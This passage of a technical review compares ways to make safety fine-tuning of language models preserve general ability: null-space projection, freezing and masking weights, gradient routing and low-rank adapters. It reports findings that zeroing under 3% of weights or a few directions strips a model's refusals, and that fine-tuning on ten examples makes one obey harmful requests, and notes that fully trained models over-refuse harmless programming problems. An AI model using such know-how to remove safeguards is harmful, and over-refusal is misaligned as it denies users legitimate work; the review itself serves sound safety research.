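| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
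| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (instruction following) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Both models became safer on every safety test, though both were already fairly safe on most. General scores changed by at most 1.2 points, except for Llama's AlpacaEval win rate, which fell by 2.92. Niu and colleagues, however, report the largest drop as 2.67%. Two of the general tests, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, share sources with the projector's data, so the other five are better evidence that the protection extends to new material. None of the fourteen tests measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

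Some other methods made the models about as safe as NSPO did but lowered their math scores much more. W-DOOR, which trains a model to refuse and to unlearn harmful answers, brought Qwen's average attack success rate to 3.75%, against 3.21% for NSPO, but halved its MATH score from 74.80 to 37.15. On Llama, DPO with safety labels brought the average attack success rate to 4.28%, against 3.10% for NSPO, but lowered the GSM8K score from 75.44 to 62.55. BFPO, which trains on both safety and helpfulness data, beat NSPO on six of the seven general tests on Llama, but its average attack success rate was higher, at 6.66%.

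These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the projection, because the methods also use different training algorithms. The algorithm could matter a lot. NB-LoRA's paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original behaviour than supervised fine-tuning does.

The cleanest test compares GRPO with no constraint, GRPO with a KL penalty, and NSPO. Niu and colleagues found that unconstrained GRPO made the models safe but considerably reduced their general ability. The KL penalty prevented most of that loss but made the safety training much less effective, while NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. This is good evidence for the projection, but weaker evidence that it beats a KL penalty, since the comparison includes only one penalty strength. That strength is also unclear, because the main text gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 and the list of hyperparameters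 gives it as 0.001.

The projection lengthened each training step by about 5% on Llama and 8% on Qwen, compared with 34% and 37% for the KL penalty. Training NSPO on all the safety data instead of 40% made almost no difference. Niu and colleagues call the method data-efficient, but they didn't train the competing methods on the smaller set, so those might have worked as well with less data too.

### How much the projector's design matters

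Niu and colleagues varied the projector on Qwen. The table shows average scores on six safety tests and on the seven general tests. Before safety training, the safety average was 9.32 and the general average was 58.87.

| Projector | Attack success rate | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.05 | 4.22 | 59.13 |
| Cut-off 0.005 | 4.36 | 59.12 |
| Cut-off 0.0005 | 4.71 | 59.32 |
| 512 examples | 4.11 | 58.77 |
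| 1,024 examples | 4.89 | 59.34 |
| 1,536 examples | 4.76 | 59.41 |
| 2,048 examples | 4.53 | 59.22 |
| Code only | 4.37 | 59.17 |
| General instructions only | 5.39 | 59.33 |
| Maths only | 4.86 | 59.33 |
| Mixture of all three | 4.53 | 59.34 |

Changing the cut-off a hundredfold had the expected effect on safety, but it moved the average attack success rate by only half a point and the general score by 0.2. Niu and colleagues recommend a moderate cut-off, although the middle value wasn't the best on either measure. They also conclude that using more examples preserves ability better but makes the model less safe. The scores fit this conclusion between 512 and 1,024 examples, but not above 1,024.

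The choice of data also made little difference. A projector built from the mixture scored only 0.01 points higher in general ability than one built from maths alone, and one built only from code left GSM8K at 83.17, above its starting score. One explanation is that inputs from different kinds of text occupy largely the same directions, as NB-LoRA's results on new benchmarks also suggest. Another is that reinforcement learning damaged Qwen so little that almost any projector would have sufficed. Scores for an unconstrained run on the same tests would help distinguish these explanations, but Niu and colleagues show that comparison only as a chart.

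### Origins in knowledge editing

NSPO takes its projector from a method for correcting individual facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat a matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table. An input k, the key, represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the output v, the value, represents the answer. To install new facts with keys K₁ and values V₁, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimizes

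‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where Kₚ contains the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term installs the facts, the second keeps the update small and the third protects the earlier edits. A formula gives the solution directly, with no training loop. The projector P protects everything else. It comes from 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, with a cut-off of 0.01.

After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a similar method with no projection. On GPT-J, an older model, MEMIT reached 98.6%, so the projection could add little. The projection only partly protected closely related facts. The share of these that Llama still got right fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

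Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results and then tested the method with more edits. After 5,000 edits, the success rate had fallen to about 49% on all four models they tested, which is what guessing between the old and new answers would give. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They suspect that the edits had filled up the null space. GPT-J's success rate recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits. They can't explain this recovery, which may be an error in the evaluation.

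Safety training makes one broad change instead of thousands of separate ones, so it may never fill the null space. But a developer who applies several safety edits in a row could fill it, and the result shows how far an approximate guarantee can fail once updates accumulate.

AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to a normalization step that follows the edited matrix. That step shouldn't weaken the protection itself, since outputs that stay the same before normalization stay the same after it. The failure more likely comes from how AlphaEdit calculates the values to install, a calculation NSPO doesn't need.

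### Several preferences in sequence

Developers often train a model for several goals in sequence, and each stage can undo the last. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses a projection to keep later training from undoing earlier training. It first trains a LoRA adapter for harmlessness and takes the singular value decomposition of its update. Later training may use only output directions that the first update barely used. To decide how many directions to allow, OrthAlign raises the weakest singular values to the average of the strongest ones and measures how much this lowers a reward on the safety data. It then allows as many directions as possible while keeping at least two-thirds of the original reward.

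OrthAlign multiplies the gradient by its projector on the left, whereas NSPO multiplies on the right. In the running example, left multiplication by [0 0; 0 1] turns [2 3; 1 4] into [0 0; 1 4], and the output for the ordinary input (1, 0) changes by (0, 1). OrthAlign therefore restricts the directions in which an update can change outputs, but it doesn't leave the outputs for ordinary inputs unchanged. Its theorem also defines the protected directions by the curvature of a safety score, while its algorithm takes them from singular vectors, and the two sets of directions may differ.

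A Llama-3 model trained for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness still gave harmless answers 87.3% of the time with OrthAlign, compared with 52.7% with plain sequential DPO. Across two models and two datasets, OrthAlign's average score over the three goals was 3.0 to 5.8 points higher than the best competing method's. The abstract reports an average improvement of 13.96%, which probably refers to the sum of the three scores, since the gain in that sum is given in the text as 9.09 to 17.47 points.

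These experiments mostly protect an earlier safety edit from later training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) also uses a null space to do this. But Lin and colleagues also tried training for helpfulness first and then constraining the safety edit. The share of harmless answers rose to 92.7%. The helpfulness win rate was 61.9%, compared with 77.2% after helpfulness training alone, so there was still a substantial loss of helpfulness despite the projection.

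## Freezing parameters and masking gradients

Freezing needs neither reference gradients nor recorded inputs. The developer chooses some coordinates of the weights (whole layers, neurons or single entries) and multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which has a one for every weight that may change and a zero for every weight that may not:

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Unlike gradient projection, this constraint still holds after Adam's rescaling, though AdamW's weight decay can shrink frozen weights unless the developer turns it off for them.

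The mask keeps the frozen weights fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change. If we again take the matrix W₀ = [2 1; 1 2] and freeze every entry except the first, the mask allows the update [1 0; 0 0], which changes the output for the ordinary input (1, 1) from (3, 3) to (4, 3). Freezing therefore preserves general ability only if that ability hardly depends on the trainable weights.

### Scoring the weights

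Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, look for such weights with two scores from research on pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. SNIP multiplies each weight w by its gradient:

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

The absolute value of a weight w times its gradient is a first-order estimate of how much the loss L would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1. Averaging the score over refusals of harmful requests measures a weight's importance for safety, and averaging it over ordinary instructions measures its importance for general ability, or utility. Wanda scores weights without gradients. It multiplies the size of a weight by the norm of the inputs that reach it, which estimates how much the layer's output would change without that weight.

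Both scores estimate the effect of deleting a weight, which can differ from the effect of training it. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 has a SNIP score of only 0.02, but a small change to it would affect the loss ten times as much as the same change to the first weight. Gradient size alone seems a better guide to which weights to freeze.

A weight with a high safety score may also matter for everything else the model does, so the score alone isn't enough. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons behind safety and helpfulness overlap heavily, and suggests this may explain the alignment tax. Wei and colleagues handle the overlap with a set difference, taking the top q% of weights by safety score in each row of a matrix and removing any that are also in the top p% by utility score. If a row has 100 weights, p and q are both 5, and two weights are in both groups,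 three weights remain.

### Safety edits that train only a few neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, turned this kind of search into a training method, SN-Tune. They treat each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, and call it a safety neuron if setting it to zero changes the layer's output by more than a threshold on every harmful query in a collection. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, so the two papers' percentages of safety neurons aren't comparable.

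SN-Tune trains the safety neurons, about 0.5% of all parameters, and freezes everything else. A variant called RSN-Tune runs the search used to find safety neurons on Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", and trains only the safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons.

Training is very light, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass over 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful request. The table shows SN-Tune's results on three chat models and three base models, which have had no chat or safety training. The attack success rate is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

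| Model | Attack success rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 → 2.0 | 65.2 → 67.3 | 63.2 → 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 → 4.5 | 58.6 → 59.5 | 43.7 → 44.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 → 3.0 | 53.4 → 55.7 | 33.4 → 34.8 |
| Llama2-7B (base) | 98.8 → 5.3 | 49.2 → 49.2 | 12.7 → 16.3 |
| Llama3-8B (base) | 100.0 → 13.5 | 70.1 → 69.6 | 58.9 → 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 100.0 → 13.8 | 68.4 → 69.2 | 50.4 → 52.3 |

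In these figures, the edit did not reduce capability, and most scores rose. Some of the gains are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why 50 refusals would raise a model's grade-school maths score by six points.

Freezing doesn't seem to be the main reason for the good capability scores. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same small set of neurons, 0.5% of the parameters, in the Llama2 base model for ten passes, both the attack success rate and the capability score fell to 0.0. With three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, capability was only 6.8, compared with about 30 before training. The main comparison is with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Ordinary training on the same 50 documents, with as few passes and as low a learning rate, might have preserved capability just as well.

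SN-Tune's safety gains have also been hard to reproduce. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, tested it on ten other models with 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the average attack success rate rose from 44.5% before training to 50.4% after. But circuit breakers also raised the rate, to 61.9%, when Behrouzi and colleagues added their own training prompts, so their set-up may be partly responsible. The result also depends on the judge, since SN-Tune lowered the rate from 17.0% to 11.2% when a different model judged the answers.

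Behrouzi and colleagues propose NeST, which updates only selected neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, the part that processes every token separately. To select them, they train a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a layer's activations, and pick the neurons whose weights in the classifier are unusually large and positive. They then group neurons that respond to similar prompts into clusters, train one shared update for each cluster, and freeze everything else.

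NeST trained 0.4 million parameters per model on average and lowered the attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 1.0%, and LoRA adapters of rank 1 lowered it to 7.6%. With the other judge, the rates were much closer, at 3.9% for NeST, 3.2% for full fine-tuning and 4.4% for LoRA. The training data contained equal numbers of harmless questions with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals, which discourages a model from refusing everything.

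This time capabilities fell. Average accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC (multiple-choice science questions), and from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K. Behrouzi and colleagues call these changes minor, but the drops of four to five points on MMLU and ARC are larger than those in many of the unconstrained runs in earlier sections. They compare NeST's capability scores only with those of the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether full fine-tuning would have reduced capabilities more.

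The refusal test for NeST is also easy, because its 500 harmless questions came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples. NeST models refused 0.9% of the questions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

The selection of neurons is fairly stable. Sets chosen with different random seeds overlapped by 76.8% on average (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either), and sets chosen with different collections of harmful prompts overlapped by 90.2%. This doesn't show that only these neurons would work. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in the attention part of the network, which moves information between tokens, while NeST trains none there. Training in either place can produce refusals, so a safety edit may have many possible locations. Training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would be a simple test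 of how much the selection adds.

### How localised is safety?

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether safety occupies its own small part of a model. They used Llama2-7B-Chat, which refused all their harmful test requests in normal use. They then set fewer than 3% of its weights to zero, choosing those with high safety scores and excluding any that were also important for utility (the set difference). The attack success rate rose to nearly 100%, both in normal use and under two kinds of attack, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Zeroing the weights with the highest safety scores, without excluding those important for utility, also destroyed safety, but accuracy fell to about 0.35.

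The six tests offer two or four possible answers per question, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. An accuracy of 0.35 means the model had lost essentially all the ability these tests measure, and a fall from 0.58 to just above 0.5 erases more than a third of its lead over guessing. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would have counted as unsafe.

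Their other experiment avoids the first problem. They removed a few output directions that mattered for safety and were orthogonal to the main directions for utility. After they removed six of these directions, the attack success rate was 71% under normal use and above 90% under the two attacks, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety was strongly localised, using their own scores. Deactivating about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat raised its average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered its average capability from 36.5 to 34.8. Deactivating the same number of random neurons gave averages of 6.0% and 35.6.

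If safety depends on so few weights, freezing them during later fine-tuning might preserve it. Wei and colleagues tried this while training the model on n examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Weights frozen | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.61% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19.22% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
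| 28.83% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.05% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.27% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Wei and colleagues found that freezing weights helped substantially only with 10 training examples, and they count it as effective only when they also froze more than half the weights. Even then, nearly a quarter of harmful requests succeeded. With 50 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights made no difference.

The deletion experiments show that refusals need those few weights, but the freezing experiment shows that leaving them unchanged isn't enough, since changes elsewhere can stop the model from refusing. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Similarly, freezing the weights that matter most for general ability during a safety edit may not preserve that ability if changes to other weights can affect how the model uses it.

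RSN-Tune is meant to place the edit where later training is less likely to disturb it. After unconstrained fine-tuning on grade-school maths, Llama2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 41% with no extra safety training, 38% with SN-Tune and 26% with RSN-Tune. For Mistral, the figures were 79%, 72% and 41%. RSN-Tune therefore made the edit somewhat more durable, but still far from secure. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons.

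### Freezing whole layers

Freezing a block of layers worked much better for Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that teach it to be an absolutely obedient agent. With nothing frozen, 99.80% of harmful requests then succeeded. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15%. The model has 32 layers, so most of it could still change.

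Zheng and colleagues argue that much apparent forgetting is "spurious", meaning the model still has the old ability but no longer applies it. As evidence, they took the model that had become fully unsafe and trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, which restored its safety to about 99%. They traced the problem to the early steps of new training, when changes that start in the bottom layers and accumulate through the higher ones undo the old behaviour. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that deactivating the safety neurons in the first ten layers was enough to break Llama2-7B-Chat's safety almost completely.

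The result may differ from Wei and colleagues' because of the shape of the mask. Freezing scattered weights leaves some weights trainable in every layer, whereas freezing the bottom layers fixes the early features that the rest of the model depends on. But the training data differed too, and Zheng and colleagues used only ten examples, the one condition in which Wei and colleagues also saw a benefit. It would be useful to test 50 or 100 examples. Zheng and colleagues say they don't mean the result as a defence against jailbreaks.

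Freezing layers also makes new learning harder. When Zheng and colleagues edited facts into a Llama-3 model in ten rounds, the success rate was 62.47% with nothing frozen and 51.49% with six layers frozen throughout. Freezing only one layer after the first round raised it to 70.88%. Refusing requests probably requires less new learning than storing facts, so a safety edit may tolerate more freezing.

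The paper also compares freezing with gradient projection, on a small model that learned facts about invented people. After learning about a second group of people, the model answered 11% of questions about the first group correctly. Projecting out the direction in which training had undone the old behaviour raised this to at most 13%. Freezing seven layers and stopping early raised it to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. The projection used a direction averaged over ten training runs whose average cosine similarity was only 0.4, so the estimate was poor. The result is evidence for freezing when developers can't estimate the harmful direction well, but it doesn't show how freezing compares with the methods in the previous two sections.

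### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Kim and colleagues offer another explanation for why freezing individual weights works poorly. A layer responds to combinations of its inputs, so safety may depend on a combination of weights. Suppose harmful prompts produce the input (1, 1) in the running example. The outputs then depend on the sum of each row of W₀. Freezing the first entry in each row doesn't protect those sums, because the second entry can still change.

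A change of coordinates solves this. Let the columns of U be the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and write the matrix as W̃ = W₀U. The first column of W̃ is (3/√2, 3/√2), which determines the output for (1, 1), and the second is (1/√2, −1/√2), which determines the output for (1, −1). Freezing the first column keeps the output for (1, 1) at (3, 3) and leaves half the coefficients free, the same share as before. The update [1 −1; 0 0] to W₀ satisfies this constraint even though it changes both entries in the first row of W₀.

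Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, protects an earlier safety edit during later fine-tuning in four steps:

1. Record the inputs H that reach each layer as the model processes harmful prompts and refusals.
2. Decompose HHᵀ into its eigenvectors, make them the columns of U, and rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU.
3. Add up the size of the safety loss's gradient for each coefficient of W̃ over the safety data, and freeze the coefficients with the largest totals (10% of them by default).
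4. Train the remaining coefficients on the new task.

Its eigenvectors come from the same calculation as NSPO's projector, but with safety data instead of general text. The constraint is more selective because each row can freeze different coefficients. When 10% of the coefficients are frozen, 99.9% of the original weights are involved in at least one constraint, but almost all of them can still change if other weights change with them.

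The main comparison looks impressive. It adds smaller frozen shares and the new basis to the Llama-2-7B experiment from the first section:

| What was frozen | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of the original weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of the coefficients in the new basis | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the new basis thus protected safety better than freezing half the original weights. But the change of basis helped much less in the paper's ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat. There the rate was 20.78 with nothing frozen, 9.17 with a mask on the important original weights, and 6.90 with the full method. Most of the improvement came from the mask. Adding the new basis lowered the rate by a little over two points, and accuracy on the new task fell from 40.41 to 38.99.

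A two-point difference is also not much larger than the variation between runs that should be roughly equivalent. Rotating the output coordinates at random, which adds no information about safety, gave 8.21. Using half the data to build the basis gave 8.79, but using a quarter gave 6.08. Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10% (6.82 against 6.90). This may be because Adam takes different steps in different coordinates, so training in the new basis might change the result even with nothing frozen. The reported freeze ratios start at 1%, so they don't rule this out.

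Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence that the basis helps when they measured, on new text, how much of the layers' input activity lay along the protected coordinates. In the original basis, a 10% mask covered 32.1% of the activity on safety text and 28.7% on maths problems. In the new basis, it covered 53.0% and 35.9%. The mask became more specific to safety, though it still covered a good deal of the activity on maths problems.

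WSR-Tune could in principle confine a safety edit instead, if its basis and mask were built from general text. This would be a less strict version of NSPO, protecting selected coefficients rather than whole input directions.

Kim and colleagues also report that SN-Tune performed worse than unprotected fine-tuning in most of their tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54.35 with SN-Tune and 9.28 with unprotected fine-tuning. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because they describe SN-Tune as freezing safety neurons, while Zhao and colleagues use it to do the opposite.

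### Masks that depend on the training example

The masks described so far are the same for every training example, and developers have to find where an ability is already located in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose in advance where an ability should form. They give each kind of training data its own mask, so that one kind can update only one region of the network. If a dangerous ability forms only in that region, the developer can delete the region afterwards.

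Their masks usually act on activations, the numbers that pass between layers. If a is an activation and m its mask for the current example, the network computes

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the model's output is unchanged. When m = 0, however, the example can't train the earlier weights through that activation.

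In a simple demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

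Cloud and colleagues found an effect they call absorption when they trained a 303-million-parameter language model. They routed a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the model's internal state. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. Absorption matters because labels for dangerous data are never complete. If developers filter out the examples they recognise, the model can still learn from those they miss. With routing, the ability learned from missed examples may end up in the same removable region as the ability learned from labelled ones.

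Gradient routing can remove knowledge by adding extra neurons to a model, routing updates from the unwanted data to them during training, and then deleting them. A few steps of training on the remaining data repair the damage from the deletion. In a test on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, the unwanted stories were those that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed the knowledge better than every alternative tested, including retraining on filtered data. The method has also been scaled to a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Its drawback is that the model has to be trained this way from the start.

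Activation masks also let unwanted data train the last matrix in a feed-forward block. This matrix turns the hidden activations h into the output, and its gradient is the output's gradient multiplied by hᵀ. Blocking the gradient that flows back into h doesn't change this product. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) solves this problem by zeroing the gradients of the parameters themselves. For data to be forgotten, the method updates only the removable parameters. For all other data, it switches those parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

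That second step addresses a weakness of gradient masks used alone. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses a simple case in which one example updates only a set of "memorization" neurons and all other data updates only the remaining neurons. If the memorization neurons stay active while the others learn, the others may come to rely on them. Deleting the memorization neurons would then harm more than the model's memory of that example.

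Two papers from October 2026 extend routing beyond training from scratch on text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks (experts). The method freezes the shared parameters and trains only the experts and routers. Hazardous text updates a few designated experts, and general text updates the original ones with the designated experts switched off. This keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already contain. According to the paper, that knowledge should decay as the original experts train on general text, which seems less certain than deletion.

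*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning. The model has a retain adapter and a removable forget adapter. When a detector flags an answer as unintended behaviour, the method blocks the update to the retain adapter and doubles the update to the forget adapter. The doubling keeps the total training pressure about the same, and is meant to let the behaviour develop in the forget adapter at the usual rate instead of suppressing it. An unintended answer that the detector misses can still train the retain adapter, so the method depends on the detector and on absorption to compensate for its mistakes.

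## Rank and placement of low-rank adapters

A LoRA adapter usually scales the product BA before adding it to the frozen weights:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank. Each of the r rows of A measures the input along one direction, and the r columns of B turn those measurements into changes to the output. Developers choose r and α before training starts, and α is often 16 or 32.

### What a low rank restricts

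For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, one for every 2,048 weights in the matrix. But a model has hundreds of matrices, and in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million parameters in total. A reinforcement learning run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, gives the model at most 320,000 right-or-wrong signals, so even rank-1 adapters have more than enough capacity to learn from them. In the company's reinforcement learning experiments, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full training did.

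A low rank therefore limits how many directions change but doesn't ensure that those directions are harmless. Take the matrix W₀ = [2 1; 1 2] again and suppose that ordinary text produces the input (1, 1). With α/r = 1, the adapter with A = (1, −1) and B = (1, 0)ᵀ adds [1 −1; 0 0], which leaves the output at (3, 3). The adapter with A = (1, 1) and the same B adds [1 1; 0 0], which changes the output to (5, 3). Both updates have rank one and are equally large.

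Training decides which of these updates the adapter makes, but the starting point also matters. A usually starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the adapter does nothing at first. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ, while the gradient for A is zero because B is zero. After one plain gradient step, the change to the weights is

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G AᵀA

This is the full-training step with its inputs filtered through the random rows of A. Each of these rows overlaps slightly with almost every input, so the filter doesn't protect ordinary text the way a null-space projector does.

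The training data can also make a low-rank edit harmful. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), LoRA training on SafeChain, a safety dataset with long written-out reasoning, lowered the accuracy of several reasoning models on two maths tests by about 20%. Accuracy fell even though the training data included extra reasoning problems.

### Rank 1 on reasoning models

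Full training uses far more than one direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The matrix in the running example, with singular values 3 and 1, has a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9 ≈ 1.1. When full training taught a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse, the updates had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

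Safety seems to need far fewer directions. Wei and colleagues, for example, disabled most of a model's refusals by removing six directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore conjecture that full training makes many unnecessary changes, and that these changes damage reasoning.

The paper appeared in July 2025 and was later revised. Its experiments use models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each harmful request in the training data comes with a one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Full training made five passes over the data. LoRA training made ten, with rank-1 adapters in the feed-forward part of each layer. The safety test has 310 harmful requests with no jailbreaks, and the reasoning tests cover competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming.

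Full training made the models safe but less accurate. The best LoRA checkpoints of the 7B model were more accurate than the original model on every test but scored about 0.03 lower on safety than the fully trained model. The 14B model with LoRA was about as safe as the fully trained one and slightly less accurate than the original. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints probably overstates LoRA's results a little, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

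Some of the performance loss from full training comes from refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully trained models often refuse programming problems unless the prompt forces them to start writing code. The training data may encourage this, since every example teaches the model to stop thinking and decline.

On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best final scores for both reasoning accuracy and safety. Accuracy fell slightly between ranks 1 and 8 and further at higher ranks. Safety fell between ranks 4 and 64, though full training was safer than rank 64. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimize.

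The scaling constant α, which seems to have been 16 for every rank, may also explain part of this pattern. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that high-rank adapters forgot much more with α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although they learned the new task equally well under both settings.

### The learning rate

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both LoRA and full training. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. The fully trained models may therefore have lost more reasoning ability than the LoRA models because their learning rate was too high.

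*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows why a fair comparison between LoRA and full training needs several learning rates for each method. When it compares each method only at its best learning rate for the new task, LoRA learns less and forgets less, as earlier work had found. But full training at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less. With the same optimizer as in pretraining, some fully trained checkpoint always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. These experiments don't involve safety edits.

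### Which matrices and layers

The feed-forward part of a layer in these models has three matrices. The up-projection U turns the input x into a longer vector, the gate G determines how much of each entry passes through, and the down-projection D turns the result into the layer's output:

output = D(f(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where f is a fixed nonlinear function. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put a rank-1 adapter on one of the three matrices at a time. An adapter on the up-projection alone often did as well as adapters on all three, and did better on the programming tests. An adapter on the down-projection alone gave a clearly worse trade-off between safety and reasoning, and the gate alone also did worse than the up-projection.

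They don't give a reason. One possible reason is that the gate makes the effect of an up-projection adapter depend on the input. A change to an entry of Ux reaches the output only when the gate lets that entry through, whereas a rank-1 adapter on the down-projection always changes the output along the same line. But this wouldn't explain why adapters on the gate projection did worse.

Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test attention alone, but Thinking Machines did, on tasks unrelated to safety, and found that attention-only adapters learned less than feed-forward adapters with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion, respectively).

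The depth of the adapter also mattered. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapters on layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40 of the 48-layer 14B model, using only the up-projections. The middle range gave the best trade-off. Its adapters matched those on all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and were only slightly worse on programming, with about 300,000 trained parameters in a model of 14 billion. The experiment covers one model, and because the three ranges overlap, it shows only roughly where the useful layers are.

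### A linear theory of excess rank

The revised paper explains why low rank might protect reasoning with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A single matrix W maps inputs to outputs. Each task has a signal subspace, which contains the input directions that determine the right answer, and all the other directions carry only weak noise. If Θ is the right matrix for a task, P is the projection onto its signal subspace, and s and σ are the strengths of the signal and the noise, then the expected squared error is

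L(W) = s²‖(W − Θ)P‖² + σ²‖W(I − P)‖²

Training starts from the matrix that is perfect for the base task, where the base task represents reasoning, and minimizes the loss on the safety task. The theory assumes that the two tasks' signal subspaces are orthogonal and that each task's noise is weak compared with the other task's signal.

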